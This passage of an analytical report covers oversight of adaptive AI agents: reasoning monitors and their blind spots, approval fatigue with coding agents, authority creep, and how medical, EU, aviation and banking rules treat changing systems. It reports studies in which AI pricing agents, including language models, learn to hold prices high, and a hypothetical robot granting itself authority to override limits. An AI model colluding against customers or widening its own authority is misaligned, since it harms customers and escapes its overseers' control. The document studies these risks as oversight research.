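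A few studies do measure parts of governability. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags likely harm. With Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm that came from changed instructions or memories but only 55% of the harm from changed tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless even when the tool it runs is flawed. One tool, for example, removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have done so by default. The researchers couldn't analyse Grok 4.3 this way because its full reasoning is encrypted. *DriftGuard* (2026) tries to act earlier, with a detector trained to flag memories that are likely to cause drift, before the agent acts on them.

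Tallam's rollback experiment and the work on permission checkers also examined reversal. In 48 further histories, Zhang and colleagues used existing software that stores many versions of a program and selects the best. After the rule changed, the software kept selecting an unsafe version in 22 histories because it ranked the versions by their old test scores, even though a correct version was stored each time. Running the current tests on the stored versions fixed this on the original set of tests, but a few programs still failed on new combinations of events.

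Detecting the fault was also not enough to fix it, because under one common rule the current program stays in use if it and all its proposed replacements fail the tests. Another rule instead restored an earlier version after checking it against the current tests. The resulting programs were correct and kept much of the savings, still costing over 43% less to run.

*Springdrift* (2026) is closer to everyday use. Its developers ran an agent for 23 days on software designed to let people reconstruct the agent's decisions afterwards, though they call their evidence limited. Tests with people in the purchasing clerk's position seem to be rare, and the fact that software catches 71% of harmful outputs is weak evidence of how many a clerk with forty other tasks would catch.

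An experiment could test governability directly by giving 60 clerks six months of simulated invoices, compressed into a few weeks. One group would work with a purchasing agent that adapts, and another with a frozen one. A third group's agent would learn the same things as the first group's, but its changes would arrive in monthly releases with written descriptions. Comparing the first and third groups would separate the effect of change itself from the effect of unannounced change. After one, three and six simulated months, the researchers would introduce some harmful and some useful changes and measure how well the clerks cope with them.

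| What overseers need to do | What the researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| Know what the agent does | The share of changes the clerks notice, how long it takes them, and how well they predict the agent's decisions on new invoices |
| Judge it | How often they tell a harmful change from a useful one |
| Intervene | The time they need to stop a particular behaviour, and the payments that go out meanwhile |
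| Reverse it | How much of the earlier behaviour returns, and how much useful learning is lost |
| Establish who answers for it | How often they trace a bad payment to the correction, note or setting that caused it |

The last measurement would need more precision than current studies offer. Das and colleagues can attribute a failure to an agent's adaptation as a whole, but they note that attributing it to one note or tool would require a second agent that differs only in that item. In the proposed experiment, the researchers would know the right answer because they introduced the change.

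Payment accuracy would have to stay about the same in all three groups, since otherwise the clerks might be reacting to a better or worse agent. If adaptation weakens governance, the first group's scores should fall between the first month and the sixth relative to those of the clerks with a frozen agent, who would also be gaining practice. If the first and third groups' scores fall equally, the amount of change is the cause, and announcing it doesn't help. If the first group keeps up with the frozen-agent group, the claim is wrong for agents of this kind, even if they score badly on refusing harmful requests.

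## Whether beneficial adaptation can weaken governance

Until somebody runs an experiment like that, the claim that adaptation can weaken governance while it improves performance depends mostly on an argument. It has four premises:

- A company has good grounds to let a system act alone only if it has evidence of how the system behaves and can correct it.
- Adaptation changes the behaviour that the evidence described.
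- Better performance is evidence only about what somebody measures.
- Overseers renew their evidence more slowly than the system changes.

If all four hold, the grounds for letting the system act weaken while its performance rises.

The finance department let the purchasing agent approve small invoices because it had done well on a few hundred old ones and because the clerk could correct it. Suppose that by September it makes half as many known mistakes as it did in January. If an auditor asks why the agent is still allowed to approve payments alone, the finance manager can point to a trial of the agent as it was in January and a low count of the mistakes people happened to notice. The clerk can still correct the agent, but now has to search 900 notes first.

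None of this shows that the agent is doing harm or is likely to. A lift may be safer than ever after a mechanic replaces half its parts, but last year's inspection certificate is no longer a reason to think so. It follows only that the company has lost some of its justification for relying on the agent and some of its ability to correct it. The company could recover both without finding a fault in the agent.

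How much evidence a company needs also depends on the stakes. A building manager needs very little evidence to let a controller adjust the ventilation, so the argument matters most for systems that can do serious damage before anyone notices.

### Two agents with the same record

If an agent has paid thousands of invoices without trouble, the company may not need another trial, depending on how much of that record still applies after the agent has adapted. Qin and colleagues argue that a good record isn't enough, because it is evidence about past behaviour, while authorisation is a claim about the future. An operator who has watched a robot behave well for months still can't prove that its effective authority hasn't widened somewhere unobserved, through a stored memory or a new skill. But nobody can prove this about a frozen system either, and all evidence about the future comes from the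 past.

Suppose two companies each run a purchasing agent for a year. Each agent handles 500 invoices a week, or 26,000 in all, and neither makes a serious mistake, such as a payment the company can't recover. One agent stays the same all year, while the other revises its notes every weekend, so each of its versions handles only 500 invoices.

As with the 300 simulated agents, a clean record only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. After *n* invoices without a serious mistake, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. The frozen agent has handled 26,000 invoices, so its limit is about one mistake in 8,700. The adapting agent's current version has handled only 500, so its limit is about one in 167.

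That comparison is too harsh on the adapting agent, because each version shares most of its notes with the one before. The company using it could instead treat the year as a test of the learning process, which produced 52 versions without a serious mistake. By the same rule, at most about 6% of versions are likely to make a serious mistake in their week of use. Over the next year, the first company should allow for up to about three serious mistakes, and the second for up to about three weeks with at least one. A single week could contain a hundred serious mistakes, and they could continue into later weeks, since a faulty note stays in the file until somebody finds it.

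Good results are therefore evidence about an adapting system, but the company has only 52 observations of it, not the 26,000 it seems to have. That may still be enough where mistakes do little harm and are soon discovered. The calculation also assumes that people notice every serious mistake, but a system can drift unnoticed while its results stay steady.

Performance figures may not show whether a robot does only what it is permitted to do. Qin and colleagues describe ASPIRE, a system from Nvidia that writes new skills for robots from records of its own attempts and keeps the ones that pass testing. Its success rate on unfamiliar long tasks rose from 4% to 31% with no human involved. As published, ASPIRE has no limits on what a new skill may do and no authorised procedure for changing such limits. Qin and colleagues consider it reasonable for capability researchers to omit these, and have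 built their own governance system that would provide them. The 31% success rate shows only that the skills work, so anyone using such a robot in a warehouse would need other evidence that it does only what they have allowed.

### Frozen systems go stale too

As the paediatric admission model showed, freezing the agent would not preserve the company's evidence for long. The invoices could change, leaving the company with excellent evidence about kinds of invoice that nobody sends any more.

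In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) find the same trade-off in telecommunications network control. They grade controllers by how adaptable they are, from those that follow fixed rules, to those with settings that operators choose, to those updated periodically from data, to those that adapt themselves continuously. More adaptable controllers can cope better with changing conditions, but they need more monitoring and protection against bad updates.

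The objection is right that evidence about frozen systems also expires, but a frozen agent that no longer suits its suppliers often fails in ways people notice. If the courier switches to one monthly bill, the frozen agent rejects it every month until somebody complains. The adapting agent writes a note and carries on, perhaps correctly, and the company has no reason to look. Some frozen systems do fail silently, such as an intrusion detector that misses a new kind of attack. But overseers of a frozen system can often tell from falling performance that their evidence is out of date, whereas an adapting system's performance can improve while the evidence about it goes out of date.

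How quickly that happens depends on how often somebody tests. The purchasing agent writes about 150 notes a month. If one in 100 changes how it handles an important kind of invoice, there are about 1.5 such changes a month. If they occur at random, the chance that none has occurred in the *t* months since the last test is *e*^(−1.5*t*). That is 95% after a day, 71% after a week and 22% after a month. Six months after the January trial, it is close to zero.

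The easiest premise to make false is therefore that overseers renew their evidence too slowly. A company that replays a few hundred invoices through its agent every night has fairly fresh evidence, at least about those kinds of invoice. The argument applies only weakly to that company, however much its agent learns.

It is also weaker when the system can't act alone. Zhang and colleagues treat adaptability and delegated control as separate properties, so a controller could adapt continuously and still only give advice. They want a system's authority to match what it can infer and verify. An agent that learned about couriers every day but sent every payment to the clerk would still need checking, but the clerk would see each payment before it was made.

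### The comparison with employees

Human employees change too. A clerk hired in January also learns how couriers bill, but the company does not interview the clerk again in September. If change alone removed the grounds for permission, companies could not authorize their staff to do anything.

But companies keep controls on employees after the interview. They set spending limits, require second signatures and audit the accounts, and some banks make staff take two weeks of unbroken leave so that a colleague has to open their books. In effect, they keep collecting evidence about people they already trust. The comparison shows that an organisation can govern something that changes, but that doing so takes continuing work.

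Overseers also know a lot about how people change. A clerk who was careful on Friday is rarely reckless on Monday, and one who is can usually say what happened. Tallam points out that people can say they will change without changing, and argues that this gap leaves room for accountability and negotiation. But if an agent reads a description of itself before every task, editing that description can change its behaviour at once. People also learn when their actions meet resistance, while an agent that trains on its own output may increasingly learn from feedback it has selected itself.

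In other respects an agent is easier to govern than a clerk. The company can test a copy of the agent on a thousand invoices overnight and restore last week's version, neither of which it can do with a person. If the agent keeps its lessons in a readable file, the company can read what it has learned, so the agent may also be easier to inspect than a clerk. This advantage shrinks as the file grows, and most of it disappears when the agent learns through its weights.

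The comparison fails most clearly on authority. A clerk who learns to negotiate prices doesn't gain the right to sign contracts until somebody promotes them, and that decision is dated and signed. Qin and colleagues note that a robot's operator usually grants authority once, at deployment, for the abilities the robot has then. If the robot later acquires abilities that the operator never considered, nothing triggers a new decision. The same can happen with software, where the ability to do something often amounts to permission unless somebody has blocked it.

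The company can also dismiss a clerk or hold the clerk responsible for fraud. It can revoke an agent's access, but the agent has no career or savings to lose, so the threat of a penalty has to deter the people who supply and supervise the agent.

### Learning from corrections

Adaptation can also make a system easier to govern, because governing a system includes correcting it, and an adapting agent remembers corrections. The clerk has to correct the courier mistake only once, whereas a frozen agent might need the same correction every day until the supplier issues a new version. The clerk could also ask the adapting agent to explain each unusual payment in one line, or to refer every new supplier, and it would do so from then on.

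For adaptation to be beneficial, the agent has to learn what the person instructing it meant. Qin and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to grip lower on a certain glass shelf because the shelf flexes. That correction is harmless, but if the robot condenses several such lessons into a rule to override its grip limits when uncertain, it has given itself new authority. The example is invented, but Qin and colleagues also tried teaching models to refuse particular actions. Both small open models and frontier systems became more cautious in general instead of learning the operator's specific rule, and an operator might mistake that caution for obedience.

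The clerk also has to see the behaviour that needs correcting. An agent that learns well needs fewer corrections, so the clerk has fewer reasons to check what it does. And the agent learns the wishes of the people who correct it, so it may become easier for the finance department to govern but no easier for suppliers or tax inspectors.

### Who benefits

Pricing software shows how far the interests of a system's owner can diverge from everyone else's. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) uses the term "algorithmic collusion" for independent pricing algorithms that may learn to keep prices above the competitive level, and dates the idea to about 2015. The idea became widely debated because of a 2020 experiment in which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning algorithms compete in a simulated market (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*).

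In the basic version, two sellers each choose one of 15 prices in every period and remember only the last pair of prices. Each algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of every price after every such pair, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, it updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

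α sets how fast each algorithm learns, and δ sets how much it values future profit. The algorithms often choose prices at random at first, but do so less over time. Nobody tells them to cooperate, and they can't communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means that the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. Across the learning settings they tried, Δ averaged between 70% and 90%.

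To test whether high prices simply meant that the algorithms had failed to learn, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to the old level. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable. When the algorithms had no memory, or gave no weight to future profit, their profits came close to the competitive level. The algorithms had therefore learned a strategy for keeping prices high, and left "no trace whatever of concerted action".

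Each algorithm had improved by its owner's measure, at customers' expense, and a competition authority would have found no message or meeting to investigate. Testing each algorithm separately would probably not have revealed the coordination either. When the researchers paired algorithms that had learned with different partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination depended on the particular pair. Δ then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

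This kind of learning was slow. A typical run took about 850,000 periods, or nearly a century if prices change once an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used newer algorithms that apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices. These algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. In 36% of simulations, they had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable.

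Some real-market evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Where two or three stations shared a local market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. Frick puts the rise at almost a third and says it built up over a couple of years, which would fit learning software. But firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works, so we can't rule out that the stations' programs followed fixed rules.

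Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four cheap models from different companies in charge of pricing in markets with four sellers. Each model received data from the last 20 periods and could save a plan and a lesson, each up to 40 words, for later periods, like the purchasing agent's notes. Each market ran for 200 periods, or just over eight days if prices were set hourly. When all the sellers used Claude, their profits were 79% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. At the monopoly price in this market, about 24% of customers buy nothing, compared with 2% at the competitive price.

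The models' opening prices differed before they had experience of the market, and Lee describes the tendency to collude as a property of the model. Some of the effect therefore comes from training rather than runtime adaptation. The study also found that in mixed markets, Gemini set the highest prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which undercut it by a few cents. An authority that penalised whichever seller raised the price would punish one that gained less from the increase than its rivals did.

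Adaptation alone doesn't lead algorithms to collude on high prices, and much depends on their design. Some economists attribute high prices to algorithms that have explored too little, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes families of learning algorithms that provably reach the competitive outcome.

According to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), the law in many jurisdictions prohibits only explicit agreements on prices. Authorities have more evidence when sellers use the same software. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports a court-approved settlement in one such case. When independent algorithms learn to keep prices high, there is no shared program to use as evidence.

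Calvano and colleagues also see an advantage for the authorities. A court can demand a pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which it could not do with a human manager. But the court would need the version that was running when prices were high. It would also need the competitors' algorithms, because coordination depends on how the algorithms behave together.

### When overseers relax

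When a system builds a good record, people also change how they supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking, and they can interrupt it at any time.

| Measure | Newer users or earlier date | Experienced users or later date |
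|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

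Anthropic argues that experienced users still exercise oversight, but by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This would explain why automatic approval and interruptions both increase with experience. The Decoder was more skeptical and reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their interruption rate nearly doubles, but they still interrupt fewer than one turn in ten.

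These figures have other possible explanations. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The default setting asks for approval of every action, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they never liked. Anthropic's staff intervened less while success on the hardest tasks doubled, so they may have had less to correct. The figures also don't show whether people interrupt when it matters.

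Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later, more direct test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and met one clearly dangerous command among the requests for approval. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But ordinary users approve 97% of approval requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, which is also why people stop reading them.

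People also relax the rules themselves, usually one exception at a time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, though each was probably written to stop one annoying request.

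*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in companies, called authority creep. A bank introduces an agent to support its staff's decisions, then drops one confirmation step, then raises the amount the agent may handle alone. Eventually the agent has the authority of a high-risk system, but the bank still governs it as a cautious pilot. The paper quotes an account from financial services: "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". The product team owns the model, the engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance department owns the policy, and if somebody later challenges one of the agent's decisions, none of them can establish who authorised it. This is practitioners' testimony without figures, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

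Humans can approve fewer of an agent's actions without losing control of it. In the study with paid testers, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that people had approved. People caught only six that it missed. Its performance didn't decline as sessions went on. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making this check the default in place of manual approval. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic sells the product, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose which mode to work in. Even so, an automated check that works is better than approval from someone who has stopped reading what they approve. However, the user may know less about what the agent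 is doing, and somebody now has to oversee the check.

All these figures describe how people respond to a tool that usually works, whether or not it adapts. When the tool does adapt, people's trust may also be out of date. If the clerk stops checking courier invoices because the agent handled them well in the spring, the clerk is also trusting every rule the agent has written since. The agent's success therefore leads people to check it less, just as its accumulating changes make new checks more necessary.

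People can also come to depend on a system so heavily that stopping it becomes expensive. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. For the purchasing agent, let *C* be the cost of switching it off while somebody investigates, *L* the loss if it is faulty and keeps running, and *p* the chance that it is faulty. Switching it off makes sense when

*p* × *L* > *C*

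Suppose *L* is €50,000. In January, the clerks can take over with some overtime, so *C* is €1,000, and the manager should stop the agent if there seems to be at least a 2% chance of a fault. By September, the company has moved those clerks to other work and suppliers expect payment within a day, so *C* is €20,000, and the manager should wait until the chance seems to be at least 40%. Both decisions are sensible at the time, but the company now needs much stronger evidence of a fault before it acts and has fewer people looking for it.

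Most of what agents do still seems easy to correct. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents using its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that a human was involved in some way in 73%. Claude made these estimates from each action and the conversation leading up to it. It sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. Humans were involved in 67% of actions on complex work, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks, partly because approving every step takes longer as the number of steps grows.

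## How regulators treat systems that keep changing

The finance department can decide for itself when to retest the purchasing agent. A company that makes heart monitors or aircraft has less freedom, because a regulator approved a particular version of its product and the law determines which later changes need new approval. US medical-device rules, the EU's AI Act, aviation certification and bank supervision differ on what counts as a change, who has to notice it, whether small changes are added together, and what happens when a change brings an unplanned benefit.

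### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

A US manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves as its makers collect more data, that could mean an application for every important retraining. The FDA described an alternative in 2019, and Congress put it into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

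The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of each change, including whether people or software will install it, how often, and whether every device will get the same one
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing, with pass marks fixed in advance
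- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative impact

The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally makes its device illegal to sell.

One hypothetical device in the guidance monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when it detects the onset of instability. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Each retrained version must produce significantly fewer of them while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. Always comparing sensitivity with the original's prevents bio-creep, in which small losses accumulate over successive versions. More generally, the FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest modified one.

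In a second scenario, the retrained model has the same false alarm rate and sensitivity as before but, unexpectedly, can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer has to submit a new application to add this to the device's approved uses, because the plan contained no methods for testing such predictions. Earlier warnings might save lives, so the delay could harm patients. But a doctor who gets an early warning may treat a patient who is still stable, and nobody has yet tested whether that helps.

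The manufacturer also has to follow the plan's methods. In another example, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows retraining for particular hospitals and a particular group of patients. If the manufacturer has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in the plan, it needs a new application, even though the plan covered the retraining.

In all these examples the manufacturer retrains the model, tests it and releases it. The guidance also covers software that installs its own changes. The FDA will consider plans for such changes but regards them as more complex, and it suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review that covers the August 2025 version of the guidance, cautions that a plan is not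 blanket permission for autonomous learning or for new uses.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect as yet unidentified barriers. Use may be growing, though. The FDA (2026) has put one type of radiology software in its middle risk class, and its definition of that type includes a change plan.

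A device can be updated under a plan without being adaptive in the sense used here. Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a lung disease, is locked, meaning it doesn't change in use. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its maker retrained it under a plan. The update was a controlled release, in which the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

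There seems to be no official count of devices that learn in use, but the number is probably tiny. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, count over 1,500 authorised AI devices by June 2026 and describe those on the market as generally locked. The best-developed rules for adapting systems have therefore applied to very few of them.

Standards could still fall from one device to the next. Many makers get a device onto the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must show equivalence to the version from before those changes. But once the FDA has cleared the changed device in a later application, other makers can use that version for comparison. In reviewing that application, the FDA looks at the device's current performance but doesn't intend to review again whether each planned change was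 adequate.

The manufacturer has to notice if performance declines, and outsiders have little information about it. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because a decline isn't a reportable event. A missed diagnosis may be reportable, but a single report doesn't show that misses have become more common. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* looked at 34 radiology devices with plans and found that their public summaries mentioned neither continuous monitoring nor the amount of drift that would trigger retraining, though the confidential plans may contain both.

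### The EU AI Act: substantial modification

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

As of December 2026, those duties don't yet apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The law moved the date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the technical standards and official guidance weren't ready.

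The purchasing agent would stay outside these rules even then, because Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers' invoices. A better test would be an agent that the same company buys to read job applications and rank the candidates. Like the purchasing agent, it would learn by writing notes, in this case when a recruiter corrects it.

Before selling the agent, its provider (the Act's word for supplier) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For hiring systems, the provider does this without an outside body. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.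 Article 43(4) confirms that if a system keeps learning, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

| What the hiring agent learns | Planned in the first assessment? | Affects compliance or purpose? | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which licences each warehouse job requires | Yes, with limits and tests | Already assessed | No |
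| To write summaries in the order a recruiter prefers | No | No | No |
| To rank people with career gaps lower | No | Yes, if the rankings become biased or less accurate | Yes |
| To score current staff for promotion | No | Yes, the purpose is new | Yes |

Career gaps are the hardest case because the problem may come from many notes together. One note might record that a recruiter preferred recent experience, and another that long gaps need an explanation. After fifty such notes, the agent might rank parents returning to work well below equally qualified applicants. The definition refers to "a change" and doesn't mention the combined effect of several changes. A provider could examine each note, find that none affects compliance, and conclude that it doesn't need a new assessment.

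That reading seems too convenient, because the Act also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life and requires providers to monitor whether the systems still comply. To monitor compliance, the provider would have to compare September's agent with the agent it originally assessed. The total change therefore matters under the Act, though the monitoring duty makes this clearer than the definition of a modification does.

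Official guidance could settle the point, but in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still developing its guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper published that month by a Brussels research centre, includes a worked case on a high-risk system for human resources. The draft guidelines that the European Commission issued in May address a different question, which systems count as high-risk (IDPC, *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The Act also doesn't specify how precisely a provider has to describe the changes it plans, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

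The Act allows unforeseen improvements more readily than the FDA does. If the hiring agent unexpectedly gets better at recognising good candidates with unusual CVs, its provider needs no new assessment as long as the agent still complies and does the same job. But the provider would have to know that the agent still complies, and an improvement for some candidates can disadvantage others.

### Monitoring, logs and feedback loops

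The provider has to collect and review data on the agent's performance for as long as the agent is in use. The deployer, the company that uses the agent, has to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report risks to the provider. Recruiters will see odd rankings first, but only from their own company's agent. The provider can compare many customers' agents if the customers share their data.

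A deployer can also become responsible for the agent as a whole. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that deployers who modify a high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations. If the company deliberately teaches the agent to score staff for promotion, it has probably modified the agent. It is much less clear who has modified it when a recruiter makes an ordinary correction and the agent generalizes too broadly from it.

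High-risk systems must automatically log events, including those that help identify a substantial modification. Providers and deployers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If a recruiter's correction in February led to an unfair rejection in September, a company that kept its logs for only six months could already have deleted the record of the correction.

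Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. The Act calls these feedback loops. A hiring agent that learns from the job reviews of the people it recommended has this problem, because it never gets data on how the people it ranked low would have done. A hold-out group of candidates whom recruiters choose without seeing the ranking would help.

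The Act also imposes a duty to report serious incidents, which for high-risk systems starts on the same dates in 2027 and 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Slow drift may not produce anything that looks like an incident, so incident reports can miss it, much as the FDA's database can.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin may avoid some of these duties. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied most of its high-risk rules to such systems only if their design later changed significantly. A provider that was already selling the hiring agent might argue that new notes don't change the agent's design, however much they change its rankings.

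### Aviation: learning ends before take-off

Aviation regulators have largely kept systems that continue learning in service out of the air. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that covers offline learning, in which a model stops learning before approval. It left online learning, in which a model keeps changing in operation, for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats them as separate problems for safety assurance.

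The manufacturer of a camera system that recognises runways can retrain the model on images from a year of flights, but airlines would receive the result as a new version. The manufacturer then has to classify the change. Under both US and EU rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics that matter to airworthiness. Otherwise it is major and needs closer review.

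Someone has to propose each change to such a system before it is used in flight, so nobody has to discover the change afterward. The airline still has to notice changes in the world, such as an airport repainting its runways with markings that weren't in the model's training data.

When the FAA decides whether a change to an aircraft is significant, it considers the change together with all relevant earlier design changes. If the change is significant, the manufacturer generally has to meet today's safety standards instead of those that applied when the FAA first certified the aircraft. A small change can therefore lead to a much more demanding review if it follows a long series of other modest changes.

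When a system learns something useful that its designers did not foresee, the improvement has to wait for an approved version. If a landing system could learn from experience to cope better with crosswinds, the manufacturer would have to capture, test and certify that lesson before any aircraft used it. That delay does little harm, but delay matters more when a system has to learn during the flight itself, such as after damage to a wing, because a later release would come too late. In the 2000s, NASA flew an F-15 with neural networks that adjusted its controls in the air to compensate for simulated damage.

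### Banking: recalibration and split changes

Large banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and the results help determine how much capital the banks must hold. Banks need to recalibrate the models regularly because default rates change with the economy. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and monitor them after approval. It set out these expectations in *Model risk management principles for banks*, which took effect in May 2024.

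Those expectations also apply to models that recalibrate themselves. Validating one set of parameters would achieve little, because the model might replace them within a month, so in practice the validators have to examine the procedure that produces new parameters. The bank has to decide how far the parameters can move before it has, in effect, a different model. The bank is therefore responsible for noticing when that happens, and its validators provide a second check.

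A 2014 EU regulation sets a more mechanical test for changes to credit-risk models. As adopted, it requires a bank to get its supervisor's permission for a change that lowers risk-weighted exposures (the bank's loans scaled by how risky they are) by 15% or more across the loans the model covers. Some kinds of change need permission whatever their size, while for lesser changes the bank only has to notify its supervisor.

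Such a threshold gives banks a reason to divide a large change into smaller ones. Five successive reductions of 4% lower the total by 18.5%, but each is far below 15%. The regulation therefore forbids banks to split a material change this way. This is the most explicit rule of its kind among the four regimes, but it is aimed at banks that split changes themselves. If a model recalibrates itself after each of five quarters of data, nobody has split anything, and it is debatable whether the result is one change or five.

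The 15% test counts only reductions in a bank's capital requirement. A bank needs permission to use a result that unexpectedly lets it hold less capital, but a change that raises its requirement doesn't trigger the test. This is sensible when the organisation that controls the model also gains from the change. The same approach would suit the pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high at customers' expense.

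### How the four compare

| | What counts as a change | Who must notice it | Do small changes count together? | Unforeseen benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Anything that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer | Yes, in a plan that compares each version with the original | Need a new application if the manufacturer wants to claim a new use |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | The provider, with the deployer's help | Not in the definition, but monitoring covers overall compliance | Allowed if compliance and purpose are unaffected |
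| Aviation | Any change to the approved design | The manufacturer, before the change flies | Yes, when the FAA judges whether a change is significant | Wait for an approved version |
| Bank capital models | A change to the model, judged partly by its effect on capital | The bank and its validators | A bank may not split one material change | Need permission if they lower capital enough |

The strictest regimes are those in which a person decides on each change. Aviation regulators can add up earlier changes because they have a list of them. The hiring agent's provider might have no such list unless it designed the agent to keep one, and it would then need a separate list for each customer.

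### Whether the rules presume a stable object

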